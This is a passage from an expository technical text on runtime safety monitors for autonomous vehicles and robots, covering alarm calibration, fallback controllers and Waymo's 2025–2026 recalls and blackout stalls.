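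Yu and colleagues therefore tested three monitor designs. The first is rule-based and converts the text and trajectory to standard labels, then checks that they match. The second gives a language model the text and the raw coordinates and asks for a consistency score from 1 to 5. The third, the lane-aware version, adds the car's distance from the lane centre. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of inconsistent pairs that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. The rule-based version scored 0.38. With four language or decision models as judges, F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 for raw coordinates and from 0.65 to 0.82 for lane-aware data. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 inconsistent pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent ones.

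Some inconsistent plans are safe. Nine of the 100 trajectories were unsafe, and seven of these were inconsistent with the text. The table shows how well different monitors detected the unsafe trajectories. SelfOracle is an input monitor that learns to reconstruct normal camera images and raises an alarm when it reconstructs an image badly.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans caught (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe plans) |
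|---|---|---|
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 |
| Lane-aware, other judges | 7 | 21 to 38 |
| Raw coordinates, all judges | 5 to 6 | 28 to 44 |
| Rules | 2 | 20 |
| SelfOracle, better of two versions | 3 | 16 |
| Another road user within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 |

The check found more unsafe plans than the two simple baselines, but Yu and colleagues do not present these baselines as the best available safety monitors. The test had nine unsafe plans, so catching one more or one fewer changes the catch rate by 11 percentage points. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the language-based monitors flagged 7 to 10, and the lane-aware version had no clear advantage.

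Speed is also a problem because Alpamayo-1.5 makes a new plan every 100 milliseconds. A lane-aware check took a median of 30.5 seconds with a small language model run locally and 3.75 seconds with a larger one over the internet. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each score instead of writing an answer, took 102 milliseconds but had the lowest F1 of the lane-aware judges, 0.65. Consecutive plans overlap, so a monitor may not need to check every one.

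The check also depends on the text being right. In these tests, people had already removed the unreliable third, but nobody can do that for a car on the road. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, it may write "keep lane" and then keep its lane, and the check will find no mismatch. Two of the nine unsafe plans, and five of the 15 in the hazardous set, were consistent with their text.

### Which signal catches which failure

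Because these signals miss different errors, engineers may want to combine several. Farid and colleagues combined their own monitor with two cost tests and the reachability method. Their monitor alone, at a threshold set in advance, had 4.2% false alarms and missed 13.9% of the harmful errors. When any one of the four methods could trigger an alarm, misses fell to 8.7% but false alarms rose to 15.2%. Requiring all four to agree cut false alarms to 1.5% but missed 61.6% of the harmful errors. All four methods relied on the same list of detected objects, so no combination could have caught an object missing from that list.

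The best signals to monitor therefore depend on which cases the engineers most need to catch. The table sorts these cases by whether the input is familiar and whether the system is failing.

| | The system copes | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Ordinary traffic. A likelihood monitor gives many false alarms because people often do improbable things. The other signals should mostly stay silent. | A car waits endlessly at a solid white line, or drives into a stationary van because of a shortcut. Input distance misses both, and disagreement misses errors that all copies share. A progress monitor can catch the waiting car. A reasoning check can catch the other if the text calls for a stop. |
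| Unfamiliar input | A purple bus that the detector reports in the right place. Input distance gives a false alarm, and disagreement may do so too. A monitor based on the plan's cost stays silent. | A sofa on the road that the detector misses. Input distance may catch it, and so may disagreement between planners that use the camera images. A cost monitor misses it unless another monitor supplies the sofa's position, as SPARQ requires. |

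## Setting the alarm and choosing what the system does next

Most monitors return a score that rises as trouble becomes more likely. Engineers have to choose the score that triggers the alarm and what the machine should do then. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and how serious each kind of error is depends on the response.

### A threshold from 99 normal runs

Conformal calibration is a statistical method that sets a threshold from recorded runs, however the scores are distributed. Suppose engineers want false alarms in at most 5% of normal runs and have recordings of 99 runs in which the system coped.

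1. They run the monitor on each recording and note its highest score in that run.
2. They sort the 99 highest scores from smallest to largest.
3. They set the threshold at the 95th smallest.
4. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds the threshold.

Now add a new normal run. If it is comparable to the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the last five places, and the chance of that is 5%. For n runs and a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

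k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With fewer than 19 runs and a 5% target, k is larger than n, so there is no such score and the engineers need more recordings.

The method uses one score per run because a monitor checks many times during a run. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a run with 200 checks would almost always have at least one.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have recorded. For nine out of ten such sets, the true rate lies between about 2% and 9%. With 999 runs in each set, that range narrows to between about 4% and 6%.

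The bound holds only for runs comparable to the recorded ones. If the engineers recorded only on dry days, rain may raise every run's score, and the monitor may then give false alarms in half of the runs that the system would complete safely. The bound also doesn't limit missed failures. A monitor that returned random numbers would meet the 5% false-alarm target but catch only about 5% of failures. Engineers therefore can't tell from normal runs alone how many failures a monitor such as Agia's Sentinel will miss.

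### Bounding misses

Engineers can limit misses by applying the same ranking argument to failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for warning systems that predict a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car a few seconds from now. A low score means danger.

Suppose the engineers have recorded 19 situations that became dangerous, each with the safety score the system predicted beforehand. They set the monitor to raise an alarm whenever the predicted score is at or below the highest of the 19. The monitor misses a new dangerous situation of the same kind only if that situation's predicted score is higher than all 19, which has a 1 in 20 chance.

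In general, with M dangerous examples, the monitor raises an alarm if

(N + 1) / (M + 1) ≤ 1 − ε

where N is the number of examples with a lower score than the new situation. (A small random correction deals with ties.) Luo and colleagues prove that the miss rate is then at most ε + 1/(M + 1). The second term allows for rounding, which makes the bound looser than the exact 5% in the example. When M is too small for the chosen limit, the monitor can keep its promise only by raising an alarm every time. For a limit of 5%, about 30 examples were enough in practice to avoid this and keep false alarms low.

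The researchers contrast this with ordinary statistical guarantees, which they say need a number of failures proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, their formula gives about 600 failures. That overstates the difference, because the formula uses a general inequality that is loose for rare events. An exact calculation shows that 59 failures are enough if a monitor with a fixed threshold catches them all, which establishes with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. This result is also stronger because it applies to the specific monitor tested, while the conformal bound is an average over calibrations. With 19 examples, about one calibration in seven produces a monitor that misses more than 10% of failures.

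Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded driving and on a simulated robot gripper. In the nuScenes driving recordings, 50 to 70 dangerous examples were enough to keep misses within the bound, with false alarms well below 1%. The gripper's monitor had a false alarm rate of 11% when it missed 5% of failed grasps, and 4% when it missed 10%. When the researchers replaced its score with random numbers, misses stayed within the bound but the monitor raised an alarm in at least 90% of the safe cases, so a bound on misses does not show that a monitor is useful.

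In all these tests, the researchers pooled their data, shuffled them and split them into calibration and test sets. This guaranteed that the method's one assumption, exchangeability, was true. Exchangeability means that a new situation was equally likely to appear anywhere among the calibration examples. A distribution shift violates this assumption, so both kinds of bound weaken in the conditions the monitor is meant to detect.

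Even without a shift, the bound can hold overall while the monitor performs badly in some conditions. Suppose one dangerous situation in ten happens in rain. A monitor that misses 1% of dangerous situations in dry weather and 41% in rain still misses only 5% overall. Misses may also cluster. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee, which covers each situation separately, is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet than to a single driver.

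One proposal is for engineers to recalibrate after a shift, since about 50 dangerous examples are enough. But someone must first notice the shift and then collect those examples under the new conditions. A simulator can supply some of them if it reproduces the shift.

### One correct alarm in 106

A monitor with low error rates can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 95% of dangerous scenes and gives false alarms in 1% of safe ones. In a million scenes:

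| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 |
| Safe | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106. If each scene lasts ten seconds, the car gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes and a correct one about every 29 hours.

Detecting more dangerous scenes would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, since even with perfect detection only 1 alarm in 101 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Requiring two alarms in a row would achieve this if the errors were independent, but consecutive images of the same unusual lorry will probably produce the same false alarm.

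Whether 105 false alarms for each correct one are too many depends on the response. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile if the benefit in a dangerous scene is more than 105 times the harm in a safe one. Easing off the accelerator for a few seconds meets that condition by a wide margin. Emergency braking on a motorway may not, because a car behind could hit the braking car. Engineers can therefore use two thresholds, a low one that makes the car slow slightly and a high one that makes it stop.

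These figures also explain why a monitor can look better in tests than in daily use. Researchers usually test monitors on data with many failures, such as the robot-arm runs, half of which had failed. On those runs, a monitor with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate would be right in about 99 out of 100 alarms.

### How much warning a stop needs

A car that must stop for an obstacle needs a distance of

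d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the braking rate. The delay includes the monitor's computing time. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², which is firm but well within the grip of a dry road, the distances are as follows. The last column assumes packed snow, where the tyres allow only about 2 m/s².

| Speed | Travelled during delay (m) | Braking (m) | Total (m) | Total on snow (m) |
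|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 5.6 | 15.6 | 21 | 37 |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 10.1 | 50.6 | 61 | 111 |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 14.5 | 105.6 | 120 | 226 |

At 25 mph, the alarm must come 1.9 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. At 65 mph, it must come 4.1 seconds before, so the four-second warning in Filos and colleagues' crash tests would be slightly too late to prevent a collision. The car would still slow to about 12 mph before impact.

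A slow monitor uses up this distance. A car at 65 mph would travel 109 metres in the 3.75 seconds that the language model took to check a driving model's reasoning. Slowing down early leaves more time for the check and shortens the stopping distance, which is about half as long at 45 mph as at 65 mph.

### A fallback that still works when the alarm sounds

The Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998, pairs a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, with a simpler one that engineers have verified. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, trace many later safety monitors for autonomous vehicles back to it. A switching rule must give control to the simpler controller early enough for it to keep the system safe. If the simpler controller brakes in lane, a car at 25 mph must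 switch before the gap to an obstacle falls to 21 metres plus the short distance the car travels between checks.

With this design, engineers only have to prove that the simpler controller and the switching rule are safe. But both depend on the positions of the car and the obstacle. If those positions come from the same camera network that the high-performance controller uses, one error can make all three fail.

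*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this case. Its fallback must work after a drone's vision has failed. The method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

The design starts with three definitions:

- The tolerated error E is the largest difference between the true state x and the perception system's estimate x̂ that the controller can cope with.
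- The fallback measurements are those that stay accurate when vision fails, such as speed and orientation.
- The recovery set X_R contains states in which the machine can stay safe indefinitely with these measurements alone. For a drone, this could be standing still on open ground.

At every step, the controller computes two plans, a normal one u and a fallback plan u^F. Let R_k be the set of all states that the machine could be in after k steps of the fallback plan, given any tolerated error and any expected disturbance, such as wind. The plans must satisfy

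R_k ⊆ X for k = 0, …, T

R_{T+1} ⊆ X_R

u₀ = u₀^F

where X is the set of permitted states. The first condition keeps the machine within its limits throughout the fallback. The second makes it reach the recovery set within T + 1 steps. The third gives both plans the same first action, so if perception fails just after that action, the machine can carry on with the rest of the fallback plan, which it computed from the last good estimate. The commands must also stay within what the motors can deliver.

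In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a plan that would get it to the far side. A comparison drone looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, and it came down on the road.

The guarantee has two parts. If the perception error stays within E until the alarm sounds, and the controller could find valid plans at the start, the machine never breaks its limits. The alarm must therefore sound no later than the first excessive error. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor on runs with known true states. From each run in which perception failed, they take the monitor's score at the first excessive error, and then apply Luo and colleagues' ranking method to these scores. The probability that a new run stays safe is at least

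1 − δ − 1/(M + 1) − TV

Here δ is the chosen risk, M is the number of calibration runs with a perception failure, and TV measures how much the failures in use differ from those in calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ = 5%, M = 49 and TV = 0, the probability is at least 93%. If TV is 0.3, the bound falls to 63%. Engineers cannot tightly bound TV without further assumptions, so they cannot compute the guarantee for conditions that differ from the calibration runs in unknown ways. The guarantee is useful when a company takes a system to a known new place and can run trials there first.

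### An aircraft taxiing in bad weather

Sinha and colleagues tested the whole method on an aircraft taxiing down a runway in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with realistic images. A neural network trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. Each test run began in clear weather, and rain, snow or other bad weather could set in later. In one set of 20 runs without a monitor, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway every time.

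The fallback was to brake to a stop, which requires knowing only the aircraft's speed. The researchers tolerated errors of up to 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in position. As in SelfOracle, their alarm score was the reconstruction error of a network trained on normal images, in this case images from clear mornings. They calibrated the threshold on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others.

The miss rate stayed within the bound at every risk level, and there were almost no false alarms at risk levels down to about 5%. With a 10% limit on the total risk, the aircraft never left the runway. It would otherwise have done so in more than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped it, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. In some of these runs, the network's estimates were too inaccurate but would not have led to an accident. The paper does not count such a stop as a false alarm,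 since perception had failed, but the stopped aircraft would still block the runway.

The perception network had not been trained on the test weather, but the researchers calibrated the monitor on runs drawn from the same mix of weather as the test runs, which made TV zero. The results therefore support the method for shifts that engineers can include in calibration, but don't show how well it works for shifts they can't. The test also had an easy fallback, because stopping on an otherwise empty runway is always safe. The aircraft had no way to resume taxiing after a stop, even if the weather cleared.

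### Replacing one module

If only one module has become unreliable, the system may not need to stop. In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) tested a switch between two predictors of other drivers' behavior. The main predictor was a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The substitute modeled drivers as planners who want to make progress, avoid collisions and stop at stop signs, and the weight drivers give to each aim was learned from the same recordings.

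The researchers tested three shifts: roundabout exits absent from the training data, new maps, and noise in the measured positions. The table gives the average distance in metres between forecast and actual positions, first in familiar conditions and then after the shift.

| Forecasts used | New exits | New maps | Noisy positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network only | 0.53 → 2.96 | 0.37 → 1.69 | 0.36 → 7.09 |
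| Planning-based only | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.82 → 1.06 | 0.82 → 1.04 |
| Switch when five networks disagree | 0.55 → 1.27 | 0.39 → 0.94 | 0.39 → 2.27 |
| Switch when a classifier rejects the forecast | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.37 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 1.06 |
| Switch after watching the driver for 5 steps | 0.49 → 0.82 | 0.35 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 1.52 |
| Switch after watching the driver for 30 steps | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.33 → 0.64 | 0.29 → 0.90 |

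The planning-based predictor performed worse in familiar conditions, but its performance changed much less after a shift. The classifier gave the best usable combination. It had learned to recognise bad forecasts, such as those that leave the road or ignore a stop sign, from the network's worst errors in the training data. The five networks often agreed on a wrong forecast.

The last row serves only as a limit for comparison and isn't practical, because the forecasts are 30 steps long and are out of date by the time the real path is known. With noisy positions, the classifier did no better than always using the planning-based predictor.

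Sun and colleagues did not test whether these gains in forecast accuracy improved driving. The tests of predictors with different planners showed that more accurate forecasts do not always lead to better driving. Sun and colleagues also gave both predictors the route that each driver was following, which a real car would have to guess. A planner that engineers tuned on the network's forecasts may also react badly when it suddenly faces the substitute's different errors. Before relying on a switch to the substitute, engineers should run the whole car with it in closed loop.

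### Plans that are safe but cannot succeed

A planner can fail at its task without breaking any safety rule, as PDM-Closed does when it stands still behind a crashed car. Tsai and Hariri's monitor therefore checks each high-level command against the task as well as the traffic. It predicts several steps ahead and rejects the command if the car would come too close to other cars, enter a forbidden zone, or become unable to pass its checkpoints and reach its goal within its fuel budget. After a rejection, the car follows its lane and slows down.

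The researchers tested this in a simple highway simulator by giving the car faulty commands, such as one that skipped a checkpoint. They ran each method 108 times. The car completed its task in 44% of runs both without a monitor and with a Simplex-style monitor that checked only driving safety. With the new monitor, it did so in 73%. In a smaller test of 36 runs, where a learned policy gave the commands, the success rate rose from 28% to 75%.

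In all 30 remaining failures, the monitor had already triggered the fallback, and 24 involved a breach of driving safety. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main problem was the weak fallback rather than detection. Detection also contributed, since in nine of these runs the monitor detected the threat to the task late or not at all. Looking four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52% to 72% and cut fallbacks from about 17 per run to about five.

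The faults in the test were skipped checkpoints, forbidden zones and exhausted budgets, the same problems the monitor checks for. As with RAD on interPlan, the result is therefore weak evidence about problems the designers did not foresee.

### Trying again

A robot arm that drops something can often pick it up again. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that lets a robot do this. The monitor uses camera images to estimate which phase the task has reached, whether something has gone wrong and whether the task is complete. When it detects a failure, a separate program starts a recovery routine that engineers wrote beforehand.

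The researchers first trained the monitor's networks on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then on recordings in which people had marked phases and failures. The labels helped most with detecting failures. On a set of deliberately difficult recordings, average precision for failures (100% for a perfect detector) rose from 46% with 52 labelled recordings to 72% with 100.

In the real test, one arm picked up a reel and passed it to a second arm, which placed it in a box. In simulation, two arms sorted tools.

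| | Real reel packing | Simulated tool sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures | 18 | 12 |
| Failures detected | 15 | 11 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 | 11 |
| Needless recoveries started | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 35 | 39 |

The real robot recovered from 13 of its 18 failures, or 72%. With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 96%. The robot made no needless recoveries in 40 real trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7% per trial. Ajith and colleagues report no trials with recovery switched off, although most of the 13 failures would presumably have ended the task without it.

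Recovery suits this work because a dropped reel stays where it fell and another attempt takes a few seconds. The monitor takes about 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough for this task. The test does not show how the monitor handles a shift, because reel packing was part of both stages of its training. Recovery also does not help when the first failure does the damage, as when a car hits a pedestrian.

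### When every car stops to ask

A car that is unsure can stop and ask a person, which works well when few cars ask at the same time. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, employs 70 remote operators for a fleet of about 3,000. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. They can answer 140 requests a minute, which is more than enough if each car asks once an hour. But if 1,000 cars in one city each ask every five minutes, 200 requests arrive per minute and a queue forms immediately.

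Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they may also ask for confirmation before crossing, a precaution from the company's early days. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog.

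The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped at first but that the requests had overloaded the system by evening. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which may have made matters worse. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

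In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve it in the rest. One car can stop several times, so there may be fewer cars involved than the over 1,500 stalled robotaxis reported by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with the filing.

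According to SFCTA, the stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes before they reached Waymo. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

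Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. Each car followed a sensible rule, but the rule failed because all the cars applied it at the same time. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

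Most of the stops were probably false alarms, meaning the cars could have crossed safely without asking. The filing does not prove this, because an operator's answer may have prevented some bad decisions. Waymo evidently thinks the cars can cross without help. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, after which the cars need not ask at dark signals.

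This change removes the queue, but also a check. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. A car that no longer requests a check has to recognise the officer and follow the officer's hand signals correctly.

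## Checking a repair in a deployed fleet: Waymo in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reached a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car recognised the signal to stop and stopped. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and after they passed, it drove on without a new signal and hit another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report. Waymo finished updating its cars' software for this fault on 6 November.

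Showing that such a repair works is hard, and Waymo has had to try several times in public. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States must describe the defect and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so a recall need not take them off the road. The company filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

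| Filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Set off again before a school bus had finished its stop | 3,067 | Software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop | 3,791 | Restricted operation; final remedy still in development at filing |
| 17 June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones and drove at speed | 3,871 | Software and operational changes, from 16 June |
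| 19 November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and carried on | 4,488 | No freeway driving; no final remedy by 30 November |
| 19 November 2026 | Drove on while an officer's signal to stop still applied | 4,488 | Software, complete by 6 November |

Reports differ on the size of the last two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles for each, apparently the whole fleet. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in The Machine Record's register of robot incidents, mentions a report of 3,871. The June recall had the same number, so the report probably repeated the older figure.

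### A school-bus repair and its results

Drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of why its cars set off too early. The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the road.

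The feature had been in the software earlier without causing this behaviour. A change in prediction therefore caused a fault in decision-making, and testing only the new predictor's accuracy might not have revealed it.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and later traced the first known failure to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in how often its cars passed stopped buses. The company sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, ahead of its normal release schedule. The corrected software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of another vehicle's way.

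Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The two counts need not conflict, because Waymo included only citations that it traced to this fault. The lack of reported collisions is limited reassurance, because in one incident that NHTSA described in its information request to Waymo, a car crossed in front of a stopped bus, close to students who were getting off.

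On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to check whether a recall's remedy had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had updated every affected car.

This means that cars continued to pass stopped buses, but the repair may still have had an effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the query came nearly a year after the repair ended, a period that included roughly 40 weeks of school. If the fleet met equally many school buses in each school week, and the repair cut the failure rate by two thirds, there would be about 13 incidents after the repair for every 9 before it, or about 60% of the total. Growth in the fleet would raise that share further. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs to know both how many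 times cars met a stopped bus in each period and how many times they failed.

The repair may also have removed only one of several causes. Waymo's engineers were investigating an increase in how often cars passed buses, which suggests that some cars had already done so before the August release. Correcting the August fault could at best return the fleet to that earlier rate. It isn't clear from the public information whether the later incidents had the same cause.

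### Keeping cars away from floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the road in San Antonio, Texas.

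Waymo's response the same day in effect narrowed the fleet's operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars may operate. The company used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo called this an interim remedy, and NHTSA told the company to describe the final one in an amended report.

Engineers can impose a restriction like this quickly because they don't need to understand the fault first. The cars still respond wrongly to deep water, but they should encounter it less often. But the restriction depends on someone predicting where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some of those streets may have been slower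 roads that the April restriction did not cover, but either way, it had not solved the wider problem of floods.

Restrictions also make repairs harder to judge. Suppose a fleet meets 100 floods a week and drives into 5% of them, which gives five incidents a week. A restriction then keeps the cars away from 90 of the 100 floods. The fleet now averages one incident every two weeks, although a car that meets a flood is still as likely to drive into it. The chance of two weeks without an incident is 36%. Anyone who counted only incidents per week might credit new software with an improvement that came entirely from the restriction.

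While the restriction lasts, the fleet also collects little evidence about whether new software can cope with water. Engineers have to get that evidence from simulation, closed test tracks or supervised drives before they lift the restriction.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from spring 2026 in which Waymo cars entered construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to help the cars recognise and respond to closures.

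A month later, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said in its filing that the software put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo car drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that the car sped up despite signs, lights and police in the distance.

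Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, the company promised software improvements and additional operational protocols. In the amended version of 2 July, it specified that the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more once a car has entered a zone.

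The lower speed is a fallback that can limit the harm when a car recognises the cones too late. Together, the changes address both causes that Waymo named, but if incidents fell, it would be unclear whether the cars had become better at handling closures or were meeting fewer of them.

Waymo began the update on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. All its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June. The filing contains no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how much evidence the company had when it resumed freeway driving.

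Rivers reports that the November recall documents list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to get past police vehicles during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

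Waymo narrowed its freeway operations on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, according to Tiền Phong. Three days later, three cars entered construction zones marked with cones, which showed that the restriction was inadequate. The company added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets.

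The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. A complete halt is much easier to verify than the restriction of 6 November, because anyone can tell whether a car is on a freeway, while avoiding closed lanes depends on knowing which lanes are closed.

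### Known causes and inferred ones

Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether these situations were out-of-distribution for its software, because the training data is private. A construction zone that looks unusual to a passenger may be common in that data.

In three of the recalls, the software detected what mattered but later did the wrong thing. The cars stopped for school buses, slowed for the flood and obeyed the officer's first signal, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone didn't cause the failures. A monitor that measures how unusual the camera images are might have raised no alarm in all three. A separate check that compares the plan with a rule, such as "do not move while the stop arm is out", would have been more likely to catch the error, provided it had a correct reading of the stop arm.

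In the officer's case, Waymo's analysis found that the software did not reliably keep a traffic controller's command in force while the controller was out of sight. A test that showed the car one image of an officer and checked its response would have missed this memory fault. To detect it, a test has to hide the officer for several seconds and then clear the junction.

Waymo's "and/or" makes it unclear how much each cause contributed in the construction zones. Its engineers could separate the causes in simulation by replacing the recognition module with a perfect one, but the filing contains no such results. A planner can mishandle cones even when they are correctly recognized, as PDM-Closed did in the simulated work zones.

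The kinds of incident also changed. Cars missed ramp signs in April and drove between cones in May. In the autumn they entered lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, and one tried to pass a moving police block. Waymo's repairs may have been too specific to the earlier incidents to prevent the later ones. This is only an inference, because nobody outside the company can run the old and new software on the same closures.

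### A good average and a recurring fault

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. In December 2025, it also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* offers some outside support for these company figures. It found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road.

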